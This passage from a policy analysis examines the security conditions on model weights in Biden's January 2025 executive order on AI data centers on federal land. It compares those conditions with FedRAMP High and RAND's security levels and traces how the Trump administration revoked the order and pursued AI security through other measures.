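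Critics of the order in January 2025 mostly objected to other provisions. *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, a statement from the technology trade group NetChoice, attacked the labor, procurement and energy conditions, which it expected to "ultimately stifle investment". It did not mention the terms on staff, investors or evaluations, which is only weak evidence that companies accepted them, because NetChoice published the short statement on the day of the signing. Another trade group, INCOMPAS (2025), commended the order. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) doubted that the details would matter because it expected the incoming Trump administration to ignore or revoke the order.

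Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* argued that strict selection criteria, including "robust security measures", could favor large technology companies and deter private investment altogether. The condition on investors would probably have added to the burden on smaller firms. A large company can assign lawyers to the reporting, but a startup might have to ask its venture capital funds about their own backers, whose names the funds may have promised to keep private.

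Will LaRivee, writing for the Atlantic Council (2025), was more optimistic about small firms. He pointed to the provisions on consortium bids and spare computing capacity, and to the technical help the departments were to give smaller bidders. These measures would have helped small firms get access to a site but would not have made reporting cheaper. LaRivee also defended the duties to work with AISI and to advance military and intelligence uses as a way to pursue AI safety while expanding the country's capacity. He accepted that Trump might reduce the order's focus on AI safety.

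Other critics objected to the government checking AI at all. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called Biden's wider AI safety policy "overprescriptive" in the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk*. She agreed that several people should approve a step into dangerous territory, but added, "that doesn't mean the government needs to be doing that". She was not criticizing the lease terms, and her objection fits them poorly because AISI would have had no power to approve or reject a model. There is also a case for government involvement in this kind of testing, since officials may have information about weapons and foreign adversaries that a company is not allowed to see.

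Mother Jones' *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, an essay first published by High Country News, warned that the Trump administration would decide who got to build on public land. The essay was about land and energy, but the concern applies even more to the investor term, because without published criteria a secretary could have used this discretion to act against an investor for political reasons and cited national security. The argument for leaving the criteria open is that a fixed threshold would have shown a hostile investor how large a stake it could buy without attracting attention.

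On the day the order was signed, the energy analyst Joseph Majkut noted in CSIS's podcast *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025) that companies could still build on private land. Developers that had a controversial investor or did not want officials testing their models had the most reason to do so. The conditions would therefore have been most likely to bind companies that had little to report and were already willing to work with the government.

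## Turning the lease conditions into working security standards

A developer that accepted all these terms would not have known what to install. Commerce had yet to choose the standards for the lease clause, 4(h)(iv). The hardware rules due under 4(i) were to be based on FedRAMP High, a set of controls for cloud services. Officials would have had to turn both into requirements that engineers could build to and inspectors could check.

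### Decisions before the first server

Officials would have needed to decide which attackers to defend against before they chose a standard. Ordinary cloud security will keep out a hobbyist with downloaded tools, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes different buildings and working habits, and probably help from the government. Biden's order did not specify an attacker, so Commerce would have had to pick one or else choose standards without any way to judge whether they were strict enough.

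NIST writes many of its security controls as templates, with blanks where an organization specifies details such as how often it will run a test or which machines it will isolate. If a lease had only cited the controls, the lessee would have filled in the blanks itself, and a company that pays for its own security has a reason to choose lenient requirements.

An assessment also needs a boundary, a list of the machines, rooms and people that the rules cover. The lease clause covered some work done away from the site, so a boundary that matched it would have included the offices from which researchers log in. Most developers would have preferred to include only the data center.

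Someone would then have had to check that lessees met the controls. FedRAMP already had a procedure for this, described in its guide for cloud companies (FedRAMP 2023). The company writes a plan explaining how it meets each control, an outside assessor tests the controls and reports, and the company lists the remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. A government official, normally from an agency that wants to use the service, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company training its own models on leased land might have had no such customer, so the Defense Department would have had to appoint someone to make the decision. Biden instructed that lessees conform to the controls but did not mention certification, so the department could also have run its own inspections.

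Lessees would have needed the security standards early, because some measures affect the building's design. A company cannot easily add a separate room for the machines that hold the model weights, or a second guarded door on every route to them, once the servers are running.

### What was available in early 2025

The most detailed source was NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, on which FedRAMP is based. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 controls and enhancements in the catalogue's 2026 version, in 20 families. A control is a single requirement, such as limiting the number of outside network connections, and an enhancement is a stricter addition to one. Organizations choose the controls and enhancements that suit their risks. The catalogue covers locks, staff, suppliers and software in great detail but does not distinguish model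 weights from other files.

FedRAMP High is a selection of controls from that catalog. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) lists 410 controls for High, compared with 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. The High controls come from 18 of the 20 families. FedRAMP left out program management, which it considers the customer agency's job, and the family on handling personal data, which it leaves to each agency.

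| Area | FedRAMP High control families |
|---|---|
| People and buildings | Personnel security; awareness and training; physical and environmental protection; media protection; maintenance |
| Accounts and machines | Access control; identification and authentication; configuration management; system and communications protection; system and information integrity; audit and accountability |
| Suppliers | System and services acquisition; supply chain risk management |
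| Planning and recovery | Planning; risk assessment; assessment, authorization and monitoring; contingency planning; incident response |

Nearly all of these controls would have been useful at an AI data center, but they are designed to protect government data belonging to many customers. At a frontier AI site, the most valuable thing might be one file that the company's own researchers use all day.

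NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, Special Publication 800-218, came out of the 2021 cybersecurity order that Biden told Commerce to draw on. It describes good practices for companies that write software, such as protecting code from tampering, checking components from other suppliers and fixing flaws after release. These practices would help keep an attacker from slipping malicious code into a training program, but they do little to stop an employee from logging in with a valid password and copying a file.

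In July 2024 NIST published a supplement for AI, Special Publication 800-218A, which advises developers to protect model weights from unauthorized access and changes and to keep them apart from training data. It also suggests extra measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person and isolated networks. The supplement sets no minimum, so two companies could follow it and end up with very different defenses.

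AISI contributed a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and released a second version on 15 January 2025, the day after Biden signed the order. Most of it concerns people who use a model to do harm, but one of its objectives is managing the risk of theft. Under the draft, developers should consider who might steal a model and match their protection to the damage a theft could do, but they choose the measures themselves.

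To write a workable lease standard, Commerce would have needed to combine the testable controls in SP 800-53 and FedRAMP High with the guidance on model weights in the NIST supplement and the AISI draft. Inspectors could check the controls line by line, but none was written for weights. The guidance discussed weights but contained little that an inspector could mark as pass or fail. Commerce could probably have combined them by taking the FedRAMP High controls and adding a short annex of numerical requirements for weights.

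A lease would also have needed to say what happened when the documents it cited changed. According to FedRAMP, FedRAMP High is now "Class D", and the program will stop accepting new certifications under its present rules on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot the replacement for Class D in late 2026 and to offer it formally in early 2027. A lease signed in 2025 that named only "FedRAMP High" would have been citing a retired label within about two years.

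### FedRAMP High against real attackers

The usual scale for judging how much protection these documents would have given comes from RAND (2024), the report by Nevo and colleagues that Fist and Datta cited. The researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and described the defenses needed to stop each class. These defenses form five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

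| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of government standards among its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Lowest level of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, a federal guide to verifying every user and device (SL2 to SL4 each move up a level) |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors holding sensitive unclassified information |
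| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Controls matching FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equal to that for top secret material |

FedRAMP High does not reach SL4, because matching it is only one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at that level. The others include storing weights on physically separate systems, using hardware to limit the flow of outgoing data, keeping four independent layers of defense, and having a security team of about 100 people. FedRAMP High's 410 controls require few of these.

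Even SL3 has requirements that FedRAMP High lacks. Nobody, including trusted researchers, may read the weights directly. Researchers must work either through software that lets them run or adjust the model but makes it hard to copy, on an isolated network, or under a strict limit on outgoing data. An outside team of elite hackers, given employee passwords and the system's source code, must also try to steal the weights.

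Comparing the lists suggests that a careful FedRAMP High program would probably land at about SL2 and also meet a good part of SL3's general measures, though a strong security team could do better than the program requires. The SL3 measures it would lack are mostly those that protect model weights. RAND would expect a site at SL2 to stop most opportunistic professional hackers. A dishonest employee with access to the model could still steal it, as could a criminal group that took over the employee's account, and state hacking groups would find it easier still. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats SL2 defends against and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

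RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND describes the levels as a tool for calibration, not a compliance regime. FedRAMP High does seem to leave insiders and capable states a way in, but experts disagree about exactly which measures would keep them out.

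Work since the order has concentrated on the higher security levels. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, is a first attempt to write down the requirements. Its premise is that frontier developers need data center standards that are designed for their work, reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible, and can be updated. Commerce would have had no such document to choose in 2025, although it could have borrowed individual measures from RAND.

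### Moving two terabytes

The time a thief would need to copy a model's weights out of a data center depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying the file out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a modest speed for a large data center, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

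With a slow connection, a theft that could have finished within an hour takes half a year and has to go unnoticed the whole time. But the thief may need only a compressed copy. RAND points out that models still work decently when each parameter is cut to 4 bits, a quarter of the size in this example. That copy would be half a terabyte and take 46 days to steal at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

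The next table applies RAND's suggested limits to the same model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Allowed in a year | Time for the full file | Time for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | No practical limit | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 3.9 terabytes | 185 days | 46 days |
| SL3, one option: under 1% of the weights a year | 20 gigabytes | 100 years | 25 years |
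| SL4: about 5% of the weights a year | 100 gigabytes | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 600 gigabytes | 40 months | 10 months |

The SL3 figure looks the strictest only because it applies to one of three ways in which researchers might work with the weights, while the SL4 limit applies to all the protected system's network connections combined. The SL5 figure covers data leaving a completely isolated network, where several people must approve each removal and the SL4 measures still apply.

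None of the government standards contains a number like these. The closest is a control in the NIST catalogue called "Prevent Exfiltration", which covers the removal of data without permission. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* includes it only at the High level. The company must prevent exfiltration and test its defenses, but FedRAMP doesn't set how often, so the company decides. Other High controls limit the number of outside connections, block traffic unless a rule allows it, and require the ability to cut off parts of the system. A lessee could meet all of them with a 10-gigabit line and good monitoring software, and an intruder who got past the software would need 27 minutes. The catalogue also has a control that forbids connecting a chosen system directly to a public network, but no FedRAMP level requires it.

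The departments could have written a numerical limit on outgoing data into the lease themselves, but they would have faced the objection that a data center has to send data out to earn money. The SL4 limit in this example is about 25 kilobits per second. Chatbots produce text in word fragments called tokens, of about four bytes each, so the limit allows about 800 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second for each user, that would serve 16 people at once, or perhaps a few dozen with compression. A gigawatt site that had to sell spare capacity to startups could not have operated under that limit.

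One way around the problem is to put the limit on each server, which RAND allows because the protected system can be a single machine or a whole data center. But a thief who controlled 20 servers for a year could take a different twentieth of the file from each. Another way is to keep the strict limit for the newest models, which only employees use, and serve customers from a separate part of the site. Experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and need not hurt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful.

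A network limit leaves two other gaps. A developer that trains a model at one site and runs it at others occasionally has to send out the whole model file, and an insider would try to use that exception. At SL3, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. Someone could also carry the model out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket, so guards, searches and disabled ports matter as much as network limits.

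### How compliance could go wrong

A lessee could hold a certificate and still be easy to steal from, partly because an assessment can end up checking only paperwork. Under FedRAMP's 2023 guide, an assessor tests only the controls that the company runs itself and assumes that the underlying cloud service complies, because that service has its own approval. This avoids repeated work, but it could leave gaps on a federal site where a data center company owns the building and an AI developer runs the models. Each might record that the other is responsible for a task such as closing the accounts of people who have left.

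An auditor could catch this by comparing the two companies' lists of duties and looking for controls that neither one claims. Asking for last week's records instead of the written policy would also help. The most direct test, which RAND includes at SL4, is to run harmless software next to the weights and have it repeatedly try to send a message outside. If a message gets out and no alarm goes off, the certificate is wrong.

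Contractors are another weak point. Electricians, cooling engineers and technicians from chip suppliers would need to enter the server halls, and many would work for subcontractors the lessee had never met. An auditor can compare everyone who has used a badge or an account with everyone who has passed a background check, and ask about anyone who appears only in the first group. The auditor can also ask contractors whom they would tell if a colleague behaved oddly. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

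Equipment may arrive compromised. Servers contain network cards, graphics chips and small controllers, each with its own built-in software. RAND found that network cards and graphics chips were a particularly large gap in efforts to audit such code. Even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An auditor could check the serial numbers of installed equipment against purchase records and compare the software on a sample of machines with a trusted master copy. A difference does not prove an attack, but somebody should be able to explain it. A flaw that a manufacturer designed into a chip would probably pass both checks. To address that risk, operators would need to buy from suppliers the government trusts, and the departments would have had to decide which suppliers those were.

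The most likely mistake seems to be leaving the developer's offices outside the boundary, because that would be convenient. The researchers might work hundreds of miles from the data center, on laptops that can log in to it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though he expected this to become rarer. A certificate for only the federal site would not cover those copies. For this reason, RAND's SL4 treats the company's offices as part of the outside world and counts traffic to them from the data center toward the limit. An auditor should ask for a list of every place where the weights exist, then search the company's network for large files that are not on the list.

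Offices also hold secrets that take up much less space than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve models, which are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of them could leak through a glimpse of a screen, and a limit on outgoing data would not slow that leak. A rival that learned how to train a model more cheaply would have less need to steal the finished one. The lease clause covered data, so the departments could have extended the standards to this kind of information, but FedRAMP-style checks of a data center would have missed most of it.

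### Would strict rules have driven developers away?

One objection to these standards is that they would protect nothing if companies responded by building on private land. The objection has some merit, because meeting the standards would have cost developers money. FedRAMP says its traditional certification typically requires a cloud company to set up a separate organization, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff, to build a government version of its product. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict security review at SL4, because it depends on so much outside code, so a developer might have to rebuild its tools. SL4 would also give the security team the power to veto product decisions.

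In an invented but plausible example, a $40 billion site might have a security team of 100 people who each cost $500,000 a year, or $50 million in total. That is about an eighth of one percent of the price of the site, too little for a developer to notice. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, a finished site that stands idle for a month awaiting approval wastes about $670 million, as much as the security team would cost in 13 years. On these numbers, a developer should worry much more about delay and slower work by researchers than about the cost of guards and engineers.

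The same arithmetic supports the reply to the objection. If a federal site could open six months sooner than a private one, the gain would be worth about $4 billion, which would pay for a lot of security. The order, published in the Federal Register, offered some help with opening sooner. The Energy Secretary was to make grid operators report spare capacity, list underused connection points within 120 days, and work with the owners of nearby power lines on the upgrades needed by the end of 2027. The Defense Department was to carry out one broad environmental review that reviews of particular sites could reuse. But these were instructions to officials, and nobody guaranteed a lessee a connection by a given date. The order's clean power rule also tended to make an early opening harder.

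The strength of the objection also depends on how strict the standard is. According to RAND, the measures at the lower security levels for algorithmic insights are close to good practice that most frontier developers may already follow. If the same holds for weights, a lease standard at about SL2 would have driven few companies away, but it would not have made their models much safer. A standard at SL4 would have protected models significantly better against state hackers, but it would also have given developers a real reason to leave. The help from intelligence agencies that Fist and Datta urged could have made the stricter level more attractive, but the order did not include such help for lessees.

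The departments could have reduced the burden on developers by phasing in the requirements and narrowing their scope. They could have asked for SL3 protection of only the weights before the first frontier model arrived at a site, and SL4 by a fixed date. Assessors could have worked during construction so that no finished building had to wait for them. The rest of the site could have stayed at the FedRAMP High level. A developer might still have refused, but the rules would have covered only a few systems and hardly affected its customers or most of its staff.

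The security standards would have been harder for smaller firms to meet. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already ran services with FedRAMP High approval for federal customers, so they had the staff and paperwork to extend it to a new site. A consortium of smaller firms, which Biden wanted among the winners, would have had to start from nothing. It would more likely have rented space from one of the large companies than moved to private land.

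## How the Trump administration replaced the order

The Defense and Energy Departments never opened the competition for sites under the January 2025 order, so no developer had to weigh those costs. President Trump left the order in place for just over six months after he took office, then revoked it and issued his own, which offered federal land without any of the old security conditions.

### Six months in force

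Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day in office. This undercut the lease standards that were to draw on it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 5 calls for a review of what agencies had done under the revoked order, according to the US Code notes reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile. That work included NIST's July 2024 supplement, which gave advice on protecting model weights. Commerce was therefore supposed to make tenants follow guidance that the White House had just put under review.

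Trump left Biden's data center order in place, apparently because he liked the idea of using federal land. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he told reporters that week, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025). In April, The Independent's *U.S. energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos* still described him as having no interest in rescinding the order. His quoted remarks were about land and don't show what he thought of the order's conditions.

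The departments missed most of the deadlines that mattered for security.

| Due | What the January 2025 order required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible | Energy published a list of 16 in early April; Defense apparently named none in public until October |
| 15 March 2025 | Interior identifies land for clean power plants | The main text of Energy's April notice mentions no such land |
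| 31 March 2025 | Both departments open solicitations | Neither did so before the revocation; Energy asked companies for information |
| 30 June 2025 | Both departments announce winners and finish a framework for leases | With no competition, there were no winners to apply for a lease |
| No date | Commerce identifies security standards for the leases | Energy's April notice cites none |
| 1 January 2026 | Target for starting construction | Trump revoked the order first, though Energy had adopted a similar target |
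| 14 January 2026 | Defense issues rules on computing hardware | Trump revoked the order 175 days before the rules were due |

The Defense Department may have met the February deadline with an internal list of sites, since the Federal Register text required the secretaries to announce their sites only when they issued the solicitations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, the Air Force had been studying locations since early 2025 in response to an order Trump issued in January. But the instruction the magazine quotes, to "identify suitable sites on military installations", comes from his July order, so its account of what prompted the study is unreliable.

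The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* describes its leasing plan as a response to Trump's Executive Order 14179 and his July 2025 order, and does not mention Biden's. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land on five bases. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* called this the Defense Department's first concrete step toward the goals of the July order.

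It is unclear whether NIST or its AI Safety Institute ever chose the lease standards. The order told Commerce to "identify" them but did not require it to publish them, so a list could have gone to the two departments privately. Two public documents suggest that the work had not gone far. In April the Energy Department asked companies about security without pointing them to any standard. On the day of the revocation, the White House recommended that agencies create new standards for high-security AI data centers. Neither document rules out a private list, but if the Energy Department had one in April, it would have had good reason to show it to prospective bidders.

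### The Energy Department's April request

The Energy Department came closest to carrying out Biden's plan. Officials signed its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) on 21 March, ten days before the solicitations were due, and published it in April. The notice listed 16 sites: eleven national laboratories, two former uranium enrichment plants, and three sites that serve the nuclear weapons program. Companies had 30 days to respond, the same period Biden had set for the solicitations. But the department stated that the notice was not a solicitation and that no reply could form a binding contract.

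Much of the notice resembles the January 2025 order. The department aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, close to Biden's dates. It defined "AI infrastructure" almost as he had, to include power supply and transmission as well as data centers. It also expected "non-federal parties" to pay for construction and any grid upgrades. The entry for the Pacific Northwest laboratory mentions "the proposed frontier AI data center", using the order's term. Officials probably started the work under Biden's order, or at least worked from its text.

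The notice nevertheless cites Trump's Executive Order 14179 as its policy basis. The Department of Energy's press release, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), also cites his order on American energy and does not mention Biden's. This mattered for security because Executive Order 14179 has no lease conditions. An official who took it as the program's mandate would have found nothing in it about protecting model weights, which Biden's order, still in force, required.

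The department's main question about security is in the ninth of ten categories, "Challenges and Any Additional Information Required for Potential Solicitations". The department asked what "potential challenges, including but not limited to timeline, physical security, and cybersecurity" might come with building on its land. A company could have answered by describing how it would keep a foreign intelligence service away from its model weights, or by complaining about badge checks at a weapons laboratory. Grouping security with the timeline rather invites the second kind of answer.

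Elsewhere in the notice, the Department of Energy mostly described security as a feature of the land. It listed "secure locations" among the advantages of its sites and promised to tell bidders about access restrictions. The National Energy Technology Laboratory's plots in Morgantown and Pittsburgh lie inside guarded perimeters. A guarded perimeter helps against intruders on foot but not against stolen passwords, and the tenant would share the perimeter with the laboratory's staff and visitors.

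The department did not ask about investors, background checks for staff, or the protection of model weights. The closest it came to requesting the training plan that Biden had wanted from applicants was to ask what purpose the data center would serve and whether research would take place there. It also asked companies which Energy Department data they would like to use to train new models. A model trained on government scientific data could be a more attractive target for a foreign state, but the department did not ask in the notice how a tenant would protect either.

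These omissions are limited evidence, because a request for information comes before the lease terms. The department said it would use the replies to "develop terms and conditions" for its sites. Biden's order put the security standards in the lease, which was still months away, so the department could have left them out of the April notice and added them to a contract later. Still, the notice mentioned that developers might have to pay for a transmission line, but not that they might have to meet a security standard.

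Projects on two of the listed sites the department was advertising could also easily have fallen outside the order. The 295 acres available at the Pacific Northwest laboratory belong to the City of Richland, which received them from the department in 2015 for economic development. The city would have been the landlord, and the January 2025 order put its conditions only into contracts with the Defense or Energy Department. At Fermilab, near Chicago, the department noted that it had a process for transferring the plot back to the State of Illinois, which "may have different development processes". A company that bought or rented the land after such a transfer would not have needed a federal lease.

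The sites also varied in size. The department described the former enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, as designed for up to 3 gigawatts, and Argonne National Laboratory as able to take a 1-gigawatt data center. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado offered 11 acres and 100 megawatts, a tenth of the scale Biden's drafters had in mind. A data center there might not have counted as a frontier AI data center, so the hardware rules in Biden's order and its requirement to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute might not have applied.

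The Department of Energy chose four of its sites for possible data centers on 24 July, the day after the order was revoked, as Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*. It then issued its solicitations under the new rules.

### The July 2025 order

Section 4 of the July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes Biden's order in a single sentence. The new order fills less than four pages in the Federal Register, compared with 21 for the old one. It has no transition rule for work already under way, such as the hardware regulations or the choice of standards, but there was little need for one because no leases had been signed under Biden's order.

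Trump also changed which projects the policy covered. Biden's security duties depended on whether a data center could be used to develop a state-of-the-art model. The July 2025 order covers a "Data Center Project", which is any facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI training, for running finished models, or for related work such as simulation. The new test is much easier to apply because officials can read a power figure off an application, whereas they would have to argue about what counts as state of the art. But the new test doesn't account for what makes a site worth attacking, so the order treats a 150-megawatt center that stores the weights of a leading model the same as one that runs a model anyone can download for free.

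To get the order's benefits, a data center or a supporting project such as a power plant must be a "Qualifying Project". A project qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria: it has a commitment of at least $500 million in capital spending, adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, helps protect national security, or is designated by one of four secretaries. National security therefore became one way to qualify for government help, whereas Biden had made it a condition of the lease.

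Trump's order includes some benefits that Biden's did not promise. Section 3 directs the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative of financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It also directs agencies to identify existing support that is "consistent with the protection of national security", which limits what agencies may offer but places no duty on the company. Commerce could have asked for security promises in return for support, as it had under the CHIPS Act, and a loan gives the government more leverage over a company than a lease at market rent does. But Trump's order did not tell it to do so.

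Section 9, which covers federal land, mentions security only for military sites. Section 9(a) directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites after consulting industry, and to consult Commerce about which companies should get them. The only constraints are that an authorization be appropriate for the use and consistent with the law. Section 9(b) directs the Secretary of Defense to lease available military land competitively, "as and when" he considers it necessary or desirable, to support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs. These leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations".

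"Force protection" is the military's term for guarding its own people, equipment and bases against attack. Alongside it, "security" most naturally means the security of the base, and the phrase lets a commander refuse a data center beside a sensitive flight line or insist on checking the tenant's construction workers. A lawyer could stretch "security" to cover the tenant's models, because their theft from a base would embarrass the department and might harm the country. But the phrase is addressed to the secretary, so a company has nothing to comply with until someone turns it into a lease term, and the phrase does not specify what that term should contain.

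Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, does not replace the rest of Biden's security conditions. It does not mention model weights or cybersecurity standards for tenants. It drops the reports on investors, the power to exclude people on national security grounds, the agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and the commitment to give the government access to models. It also drops FedRAMP High and the hardware rules, including their penalties.

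The secretaries could still impose security terms because the leasing laws cited in section 9 had not changed, but the president no longer instructed them to. Under Biden's order, an official would have needed a reason connected with national security or the public interest to leave out a security standard. After 23 July, an official who wanted to include one had to argue for it against a presidential policy of "easing Federal regulatory burdens" and a company that could build on private land instead.

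### The stated reason

The White House explained the revocation in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, saying that Biden's order "would have saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

The climate criticism is fair, given the clean-power condition and site criteria that included air quality. The diversity criticism is a stretch, because Section 4 of Biden's order, which contains the conditions, sets no diversity rules for hiring. The closest provisions are its labor standards, its preference for including a consortium of smaller firms, and its concern for the health of people living near the sites.

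Neither the fact sheet nor the July order mentions the security terms, so the White House did not publicly defend dropping them. It could have revoked the clean-power condition and kept the clause on weights, which was in a separate paragraph. The drafters may have objected to the security terms as well, or they may have wanted a clean start and given those terms little thought. Later documents at least partly support the first explanation, because they repeatedly ask companies to cooperate on security without requiring them to.

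Most of the public argument over the conditions took place in January. Will LaRivee wrote in an Atlantic Council article that the order's possible benefits were important enough to "justify the order's survival" under Trump. Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress asked for a replacement order, and in July they got much of what they wanted on construction. Trump told agencies to find and create exemptions from environmental review, made gas turbines eligible for support under his order, and left out the clean-power rule. But the July order did not include the stronger security duties or the help from the intelligence agencies that Fist and Datta had also wanted.

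How much was lost depends on how the departments would have applied the old conditions. Commerce had not publicly chosen a standard, and a lease at the level of FedRAMP High would have left gaps that insiders and foreign states could exploit. A supporter of the July order could fairly argue that it removed an unfinished scheme whose other burdens might have kept developers away. But the government could have finished the missing part without Congress. After the revocation, nobody was responsible for choosing standards or writing hardware rules for commercial data centers on federal land.

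### Security by other routes

The administration pursued AI security through several other measures, most of which apply to the government's own systems or to companies that volunteer.

Trump signed the earliest relevant order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May, while Biden's order was still in force. Section 4 directs the Energy Secretary to begin designating AI data centers at Energy Department facilities as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate, and to treat the equipment that powers them as critical to defense. The concern was that an attack or trouble on the grid could cut off their power. Biden's definition of lab-security measures had included threats to a data center's operation, so the two orders overlap there. But Trump's instruction is to the Energy Secretary and does not require tenants to protect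 their models, and a reliable power supply would not stop a thief from copying model weights.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), he made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. He also assigned it to evaluate American and foreign systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This is close to the testing that Biden's order had asked of the old institute. However, leases under that order would have required tenants to sign an agreement with the institute, and no such lease term now exists. NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but these did not include every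 frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer on federal land can work with CAISI or decline, as it could on private land.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day as the July order, has the most ambitious language on data centers. The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, includes the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan's requirement that these facilities "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, has the same aim and is far stricter than FedRAMP High.

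The plan also recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the American National Standards Institute. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, were to lead the work with industry. This group is better suited to the problem than the one in Biden's order, under which Commerce chose the standards and only consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence director. But the plan only makes recommendations to agencies, and its high-security data centers are for military and intelligence use. A commercial tenant would have to follow the resulting standards only if a department wrote them into the lease, or if the tenant sold computing to an agency that required them.

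The plan is also more mixed on weights than Biden's order. One section, reproduced in ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encourages "open-source and open-weight" models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. The reasons given are that startups can use these models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. A developer that intends to publish a model needs to protect its weights only until release. Biden's clause would have applied to all weights at a site, and the departments would have had to work out an exception for open models.

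Congress came nearer to a binding rule. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual defense policy law, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, covering risks such as insiders and theft, and then apply it to contractors through the department's procurement rules. Because the provision concerns AI that the department acquires, it could bind a company that rents land on a base and hosts a model for the military there, but not one that rents the land only to serve private customers.

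The next presidential order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials were to design a voluntary framework by 1 August through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order has no provisions on leases or federal land.

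The 2026 framework improves on Biden's order in one respect, by making government access to models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. Biden's order left open how agencies would protect a model once they had it. The Congressional Research Service still warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, and it expects gaps if major developers decline to take part.

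Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or advance approval for developing or releasing a model. A department can still put security standards in a lease, because the leasing laws give it separate authority and a rule about guarding a server hall is not a license to release a model. The provision does show that the White House did not want a general licensing rule for developers, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

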